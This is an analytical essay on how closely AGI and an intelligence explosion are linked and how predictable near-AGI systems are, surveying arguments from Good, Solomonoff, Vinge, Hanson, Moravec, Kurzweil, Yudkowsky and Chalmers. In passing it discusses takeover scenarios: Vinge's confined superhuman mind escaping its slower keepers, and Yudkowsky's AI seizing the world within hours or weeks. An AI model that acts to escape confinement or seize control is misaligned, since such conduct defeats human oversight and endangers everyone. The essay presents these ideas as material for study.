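# Approaching AGI and the technological singularity: how closely they are linked, and how much can be understood in advance

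## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. The technological singularity is a looser idea, but it usually means a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they leave human ability far behind. Many writers have held that AGI would soon bring on a singularity, so that being close to AGI means being close to a singularity. If they are right, researchers will have little time to study systems almost at the human level before much stronger ones arrive, and will have to do much of their thinking about such systems before any exist. That thinking may not be reliable. The two questions are therefore how closely AGI and the singularity are linked, and how much anyone can understand in advance about the systems near them.

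### AGI, superintelligence and the passage between them

Nobody has settled how much an AI must be able to do before it counts as general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and mostly uses one of them: systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, requires the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of them. A stricter definition in the RAND review requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition matters because the median person cannot do frontier AI research. A system might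 therefore meet the DeepMind definition and still be of little use in building its successor, while one that meets the strictest definition could replace the researchers who made it.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard than most, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine at expert level in every field would not meet this standard, though some people would already call it superintelligent.

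Recursive self-improvement is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon taper off. In this sense recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems, but we can't infer from this how fast AI will improve.

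An intelligence explosion is a much stronger claim. The phrase, which the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, means a drastic speed-up of AI progress, driven by recursive self-improvement, that fits years of advances into months or less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) told the 25 researchers they interviewed that it meant AI building better AI, faster each time, leading to exponential growth in capabilities and, past a certain point, no need for human intervention. Exponential growth is too weak a criterion, because it only means multiplying by the same factor every year, and AI has had something like that for a decade without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. In an explosion, the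 pace itself has to increase, so that a gain that used to take a year takes a month and later perhaps a week.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here it counts as fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more. Other writers define these speeds differently. Sarma and colleagues explain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classes takeoffs by clock time (minutes to days is fast, months to years moderate, decades to centuries slow), while the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth. In Christiano's sense, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean extremely rapid growth by historical standards. The two measures can also diverge, because capabilities might rise quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside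 changes little. The definition here uses clock time between levels of capability because that limits what researchers have time to learn.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

People have used the word "singularity" for at least three different theses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each a core claim and a bolder one.

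The core claim of the first school, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so more will change in a lifetime than people would expect from the recent past. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The second, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and is the original meaning of the term. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on them. In the strong version, nobody can foresee anything about a world shaped by minds smarter than ours, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as it does.

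The third is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky points out that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curves of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the second school, which holds that such predictions are impossible, and the third, which expects the curves to bend sharply upwards. Field and colleagues nevertheless found that researchers used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, and one researcher liked "singularity"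 because it suggested an event horizon.

"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. The total time never exceeds two years, however many doublings there are, and on paper ability becomes infinite at that date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it, since some limit will intervene first, though the curve might still describe much of the growth before then. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "singularity" for any rapid takeoff, including ones whose mathematics contains no such point. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads to it, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism.

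From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, the third of Yudkowsky's three senses, unless the context is explicitly mathematical or concerns Vinge's limit on prediction.

### Proximity and foresight

The proximity claim is that AI close to AGI is also close in time to an intelligence explosion. It concerns only the interval between the two, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 can hold it, and someone who expects AGI next year can reject it because they think chips, experiments or increasingly hard research problems will hold progress back for decades afterwards. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that an early AGI is compatible with a gradual takeoff. The length of the interval also depends partly on how AGI is defined. One definition on their list is a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Such a system already has the ability on which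 an explosion depends, so the only remaining dispute is how strong the feedback loop would be. Under the median-person definition, the interval might be a good deal longer, even though the actual course of events would be the same.

The foresight claim is that the abilities and behavior of near-AGI systems are hard to predict before the systems exist. It resembles Vinge's thesis, but Vinge's argument depends on minds smarter than the person making the prediction. A system slightly below the human level is no smarter than its designers, so if they cannot predict what it will do, there must be another reason, such as how little they know about what training produces. The difficulty is also a matter of degree, and may differ between kinds of prediction. Researchers might predict roughly when a new ability will arrive but be quite wrong about whether the system that has it can be trusted, or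 the reverse. Success at one kind of prediction therefore does not refute the claim about the other.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. For example, superintelligence might follow AGI only after fifteen years, because every new generation of systems needs larger data centres and many months of experiments. Developers might still be unable to predict what each generation will be like. They might train a model to write software and discover through testing that it is also very good at manipulating people. They would have years to study each surprise, so the proximity claim would be false, but the foresight claim would be true.

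In another hypothetical world, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in four months, but researchers found a theory of training ten years earlier and checked it on small models. They can use it to calculate what abilities and goals a given training run will produce. In this world, the proximity claim is true and the foresight claim is false. Events move too fast for anyone to learn much during those four months, but this hardly matters because researchers already have the theory.

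Although the two claims are logically independent, evidence for one may still bear on the other. If new abilities tend to arrive in unforeseen jumps, an abrupt takeoff becomes somewhat easier to believe in. Conversely, an approaching explosion would make its own pace harder to forecast, even for people who understood the individual systems well. Genewein and colleagues describe AI progress as a race between the help that AI gives to research and the rising effort that each further advance demands. The outcome depends on the difference between two growth rates, which is hard to measure early on, and under exponential or faster growth a small error in that difference soon produces an enormous error in the forecast.

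### The observation window

The two claims matter most in combination, and the observation window connects them. The window starts when systems are similar enough to AGI for researchers to learn about AGI by studying them, and it ends when systems are far beyond AGI. It is usually longer than the takeoff because it can start before AGI arrives. If systems become informative three years before AGI and the takeoff lasts three months, researchers have 39 months. If only AGI itself is informative, they have three months.

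A fast takeoff therefore shortens the window, but its length also depends on how much people can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, which is close to what the foresight claim is about. People who think today's models already show the important features of AGI believe the window is open now, while those who expect these features to appear only at the end can think it has not opened yet.

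Researchers must learn what they need to know about near-AGI systems either by studying them in the window before the singularity or by reasoning about them beforehand. If takeoff is slow, the foresight claim is an inconvenience, since researchers have time to study the systems. If takeoff is fast and the foresight claim is false, they can prepare early. If takeoff is fast and the foresight claim is true, they have little time to study the systems and their early reasoning is unreliable. Someone would then have to learn very quickly or slow development to gain time.

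How much people can do in a short period depends partly on how fast they can think and act. In a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compress the events of the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People do not think any faster in this history, so it is as if technology had kept its normal pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there would be no time for slow trial and error, and that some of the work, such as reforming slow institutions, can only be done before an explosion starts. They grant that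 AI advisers could help with the rest. Ord is less hopeful and expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond.

How much people can learn during the window also depends on the size of each step in capability, not only on the number of months. Ord observes that recursive self-improvement could make the jump from one release to the next much larger, which would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power. A year with eight modest steps offers more to learn from than a year with one huge step. The window may also differ between groups. Sarma and colleagues describe the possibility that progress accelerates inside AI laboratories before the systems reach the market. Developers could then study the intermediate systems, while governments and outside scientists might never see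 them.

### An explosion that starts before AGI

The definitions of AGI and an intelligence explosion don't require AGI to come first, although most people describe them in that order. An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over AI research. By most definitions, AGI must also be able to do law, accounting, teaching and the rest of intellectual work. A system that was excellent at programming and at designing experiments on neural networks, but incompetent at law, could therefore set off an explosion without being AGI.

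An intelligence explosion might not require AI to take over all of AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop will probably be the first that AI can run by itself. It also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If that loop is strong enough on its own, an explosion could begin while people still do nearly everything else. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected roughly this course, with models becoming very good at coding first and at AI research soon after, though they disagreed about what would follow.

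AGI could also come first, perhaps by years. Under the DeepMind definition, a system might match the median person on most cognitive tasks and still be far worse at AI research than the few thousand specialists who advance the field. But if automated AI research arrives first, AGI may be one product of an intelligence explosion, a stage that systems pass through in a few weeks as they become more capable. Researchers who had planned to begin seriously studying near-AGI systems once AGI was plainly close would then have missed most of the time available to do so.

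## 1951 to 2003: The first arguments for an explosion and for a limit on prediction

Writers expected machines to overtake people long before anyone worked out how it might happen. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His argument doesn't involve machines designing better machines, so it gives a reason to expect AI to surpass people but not to expect progress to speed up.

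The word "singularity" came from another mathematician, John von Neumann. In a posthumous tribute published in 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the remark and observes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technological progress, not superhuman minds.

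### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the first real argument for an explosion in a few sentences. Written out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
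4. (Implied) The better machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. (Unstated) Each improvement makes the next at least as easy to reach.
6. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow without the unstated premise that each step is at least as easy as the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good says, but the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Alternatively, the gains might stay the same size but each take twice as long as the one before. Even that premise is barely enough, because if every step is exactly as easy as the last, progress continues at a constant pace. It speeds up only if the steps get easier,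 after allowing for both the designer's greater ability and the problem's greater difficulty.

The argument also starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than people. Human-level AI is no better at design than the people who built it, so Good's premises do not imply that it would produce anything they could not. The premises support the view that superintelligence would lead to an explosion, but the proximity claim is about AGI. For the argument to apply to AGI, human-level machines would need some other advantage, such as being very fast or very numerous.

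Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Solomonoff's model

Good's argument left out the number of machines, which Ray Solomonoff added. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research got its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version of the idea in 1996. Under Moore's law, human engineers double computing power at regular intervals, say every two years. If AIs did that work, running on the computers they were improving, the first doubling would take two years. The AIs would then think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. These times add up to four years, at which point computing power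 would become infinite, as with the shrinking doublings behind the mathematical sense of "singularity".

This requires every doubling to take the same amount of research. If each takes half as much again as the one before, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, and the infinity moves to year eight. If each takes twice as much, the AIs' extra speed only offsets the extra research, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. The original series also assumes that making faster chips takes only thought. Real engineers have to wait for experiments and factories, and if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting faster after the fourth. Finally, the series assumes that the AIs move onto each new generation of hardware immediately and that physics sets no limit.

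Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slower doubling, with the cost of computing halving every four years, and made the AI researchers something that people have to buy. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the AI side is about to start growing. *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

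- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows with spending and with what each dollar buys;
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the cost of computing falls at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

Setting *A* at 0.1733 gives a doubling every four years for as long as the community stays at its original size. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. The squared term produces the infinity, because a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast. If a year's spending is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole original community at starting prices (*R* = 1), *c* becomes infinite in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Money matters less than one might expect, because cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times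 as long.

Solomonoff's mathematical model of an explosion, the first of its kind, put about two decades between machines near the human level and the infinity point, mostly because hardware was expensive and the budget small. After the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields, he allowed about ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists. Spending ten million dollars a year, people would then reach the infinity point about eleven years later. Someone could therefore accept his equations and still reject the claim that the singularity would closely follow AGI.

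Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid. He also noted that computing costs had fallen because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that nobody could guarantee more would follow. He estimated instead that the scientific community would be at least a hundred times larger by the end of the eleven years. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, rockets, fission power and large computers all arriving in a single year.

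### Vinge on speed, and the replies to him

Vinge, who taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction, brought these ideas to a much wider audience. In a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

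Vinge's dates assumed that hardware would keep improving steadily, which he acknowledged was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that existing computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it.

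Vinge argues for speed by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out changes on living animals, one generation at a time. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster than brains can would bring another speedup of that kind, including in the creation of still more intelligent machines. Vinge was willing to think of the aftermath in months or even days. He added that the trigger might surprise the researchers responsible, whose earlier models had been inert and who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. In that case there would be almost no observation window, because people would learn nothing about the explosion from the last systems before it. Vinge (2005) later wrote that a "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and that he found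 it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to test these ideas. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list called Extropians. (Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec were among those who received an invitation but did not comment.)

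The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI was possible, but saw no reason for superintelligence to follow quickly. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. Very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and institutions. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. Hanson's own comment came close to Good's missing premise. He argued that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so becoming cleverer may get harder as they succeed. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had grown harder too.

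Vinge's reply to More mostly addressed a different question, whether human-level AI would arrive at all. In his experience, people found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, so he described how even human-level AI might never arrive. If the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, exponentially better hardware would bring only steady gains, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He repeated the analogy with evolution in his response on speed.

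This did not satisfy Hanson (1998). In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge was saying that it could happen within a few years. If progress depended on the speed of the processors doing the thinking, it was hard to explain why progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of brains, or why computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in economic growth. These facts count against a simple link between processor speed and progress, but they do not refute Vinge, because people were still doing the research and the faster computers were only their tools.

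Vinge never produced the analysis Hanson wanted. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) restated his position as the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress people would find harder to understand than past ones. Neither claim concerns how quickly an explosion would follow. He did rank the possibilities. A very hard takeoff came first, and second was no singularity at all, because people fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted the same day in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*.

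### Moravec, Kurzweil and infinite growth

A few months later Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried to specify what a runaway requires. In his model, *W* is the world's knowledge, *V* is the speed of its computers, and each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that *V* = exp(*W*). If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work instead, so that d*W*/d*t* = *V*, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought a mixture of the two was most realistic, with d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. Knowledge then rises in almost a straight line for a long time, while people do nearly all the work, before it bends upwards and goes to infinity.

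He soon doubted the first assumption, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation. But when he weakened the link between knowledge and speed, the infinity remained, even with *V* = *W*², which he reached by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. Growth fell back to an exponential only when speed was simply proportional to knowledge.

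In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) reduced the problem to a single quantity *x* whose growth depends on its size. The results below start from *x* = 1 and measure time in units over which ordinary exponential growth multiplies *x* by about 2.7.

| Rate of growth, d*x*/d*t* | Size at time *t* | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | exp(*t*) | No |
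| *x*^1.1 | (10/(10 − *t*))^10 | Yes, at *t* = 10 |
| *x*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | Yes, at *t* = 1 |
| *x*(1 + log *x*) | exp(exp(*t*) − 1) | No |
| *x*(1 + log *x*)² | exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)) | Yes, at *t* = 1 |

Any exponent above 1, however slightly, leads to infinity. Bringing the exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date. But between the exponential and the runaway there is a narrow class of equations, such as the fourth in the table, whose growth outpaces every exponential and yet stays finite at every date. (The general condition for infinity, which Ord later set out, is that the times needed for all the remaining gains add up to a finite total.)

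The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for growth of this in-between kind in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. He assumed that computing speed is proportional to knowledge, which alone gives exponential growth, and that the resources people put into computing also grow exponentially. The percentage growth rate of knowledge therefore rises exponentially, and knowledge grows as the exponential of an exponential. It never becomes infinite, because the extra acceleration comes from resources that grow with time rather than with knowledge.

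The disagreement matters less for the proximity claim than it does mathematically. Suppose a quantity doubles in one year at first, and its growth rate then doubles every year. This doubly exponential growth never reaches infinity, but after ten years a doubling takes less than nine hours. People living through it would not care whether the curve had a vertical asymptote. They would care whether such growth could continue for that long, which the equations cannot establish.

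Hal Finney, who had recently presented a similar calculation to the Extropians list, objected in 1999 that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. A reply to Finney, *Re: Hans Moravec*, complained that such calculations were reinventing fifty years of research on economic growth. The equations do make Good's missing premise precise. The rate of progress must rise more than proportionally with ability. By 2003, nobody in this debate had measured whether it does in AI research.

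### Whether anyone can see past the singularity

Vinge came to the limit on prediction by writing science fiction. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to the human level. The natural sequel was about the first human to receive the same treatment. When Vinge tried something like it, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. A writer can describe a character's wealth or strength without having either, but must think of a brilliant idea before giving it to a character. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to the centre of a black hole. By 1993 he was describing an "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers found across the future. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they encountered it within decades.

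Several of Hanson's commentators thought this claim far too strong. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, so they can learn at least the general nature of minds more capable than their own. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that prediction requires only grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, not certainty. Physics already provides some grounds, since a machine will very probably not send signals faster than light, however intelligent it is. Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects on it.

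Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson. He said he had no "killer argument" against him, only an intuition, and made the milder claim that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier ones. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's, and would merely draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, likewise described the singularity as difficult but not impossible to see past, comparing it to a black hole's event horizon.

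The writer's problem supports only the milder claim. Campbell's objection is about particular ideas and actions, and an author can partly overcome even that. A writer of detective stories can begin with the solution and spend a month on what the detective notices in a minute. The objection does not rule out predicting overall results, and Vinge's own essay predicts one. Arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, he asks readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he says, the prisoners would surely find a way out. He does not say how, and his argument does not depend on knowing. Yudkowsky later made the general point with chess, where one can expect the stronger player to win without foreseeing the moves.

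Such predictions depend on knowing the machine's goal. A spectator knows that a chess player wants to win, and Vinge assumes that his prisoner wants to get out. If we know only that a machine is very capable, we can predict only that it will probably get whatever it is after. Bostrom thought this link between goals and outcomes could help with prediction, because people would create the first superintelligences and could influence their values, and whoever knew those values would know roughly what world to expect. He made an exception for the possibility that the makers might make a serious mistake and give the machine values they had not intended. How well people can foresee the outcome would then depend on how well they understand how the machine is made, however intelligent it turns out to be.

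In one of his replies to More, Vinge proposed watching how programmers built their largest systems to tell whether a singularity was coming. If they went on engineering them piece by piece, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less deterministic, more biological methods, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out line by line, fit that description fairly well, and in 2012 they began to displace hand-designed methods in image recognition. Vinge accepted that systems of this kind would have something of an animal's unpredictability. This supports the claim that foresight is limited even for machines no cleverer than their makers, and it doesn't rely on the comparisons to black holes or goldfish.

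## 2001 to 2014: Does human-level AI lead quickly to superintelligence?

Good's argument began with a machine far cleverer than any person, so it didn't explain how human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. Between 2001 and 2014, Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom each tried to explain this. Hanson, who had organised the debate on Vinge, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how things improve. The philosopher David Thorstad later argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had not justified their assumptions about growth.

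### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

Kurzweil had a graph showing a steady trend in which a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. When Yudkowsky met him in 2001, he asked why the trend should continue unchanged once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep it going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, as he explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Moore's law reflects how quickly human engineers have solved a series of problems, so faster engineers ought to solve them sooner and make the trend steeper. A mind running a million times as fast as a brain, which he thinks physics permits, would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It might have to wait for factories and experiments, but he saw no reason to expect it to take the usual year and a half to develop its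 next generation of chips.

Yudkowsky considers the quality of thinking more important than its speed, and he supports this by comparing people with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one person. He attributes most of the gap to better algorithms for processing information. If size had been enough, he argues, evolution would have got from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He concludes that larger or faster minds are worth more than extra minds, and that better-designed minds are worth most.

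These gains also seem to have come at a fairly steady rate. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* was not followed by one ten times as long from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky also draws evidence from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking added little to fitness, selection would favor smaller brains that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more useful.

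An AI that redesigned itself would use each improvement to help make the next, whereas smarter brains did not make natural selection any better at designing brains. Yudkowsky calls the yield from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and compares it to *k* in a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could safely approach the threshold of *k* = 1 because he understood uranium. Someone who only extrapolated from earlier readings would have had no warning. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking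 that well, so nobody can calculate where the threshold lies for AI.

He describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. For example, if improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work, a million units of work produce six units of improvement. Adding those six units to the work then produces only about three millionths of a unit more, and the process stops. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", which he thinks likely, *k* is well above 1 and the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, is short.

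He expects an AI to work on its software before it builds any chip factories because software has a shorter generation time. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than six-thousandfold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year.

Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help, as every AI of 2013 did, or set off an intelligence explosion. Systems that made slow, steady progress by themselves might occupy only a narrow band between the two. If he is right, researchers will have few chances to observe a mild case of runaway self-improvement. He also thought that a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine could start an explosion. Once an AI could keep improving itself without help, it might reach superintelligence in years, months, days or even seconds,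 and he was very unsure what signs of competence people would see before then.

The fossil record is weak evidence for all this. It covers evolution only up to humans, and Yudkowsky grants that the most impressive returns all come from a single species. He also discusses another explanation of the gap: our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge, a gain that can happen only once. If that accounts for most of the difference, an AI that learns from human writing already has the benefit and won't get a second jump of the same kind.

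### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky had argued for much of this in late 2008, in a debate with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson replied that improvement comes from many separate innovations spread across an economy. Better computers, for example, depend on advances in materials, factories, chip design and software, and any one firm buys or copies most of these from others. Hanson thought a self-improving AI would be in much the same position, because its own discoveries would be a tiny share of the total and it would fall behind if it tried to do without everyone else's. He therefore expected AI to speed up the economy as a whole, without any single project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world.

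Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected human-level machines to bring on a drastic acceleration, but his scenario did not require any mind cleverer than a person's. He expected the first such machines to be "ems", emulations of scanned human brains, so that anyone with a computer could copy a skilled worker. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counted four earlier jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From this pattern he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy with a doubling time of a week to a month. The world economy now takes roughly fifteen years to double, and at one doubling a month it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) describes it, an AI might be able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

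Their deeper disagreement was about evidence. Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, judging a case by how similar cases turned out, because people who reason from the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. He also warned that inventing new concepts is far too easy, and wanted people to show that a concept works on familiar matters before applying it to remote ones. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the measured trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted when the US central bank changed its policy. Yudkowsky argued that a trend measured while human brains did all the research might likewise shift once something else did it.

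I think Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, or at least that the outside view had less to offer than Hanson hoped, because its answer depends on which cases count as similar. Kurzweil compared the singularity with Moore's law, Hanson with the rise of farming, and one online commenter with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Four past transitions are also too few to predict the next doubling time so precisely. But Yudkowsky's own method gave no number, and he admitted that it predicted only that growth would be far above any extrapolated trend.

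### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

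1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries too.

Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", since a war, for example, could interrupt the process. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but chooses a more cautious timescale.

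He gives two reasons to expect AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster.

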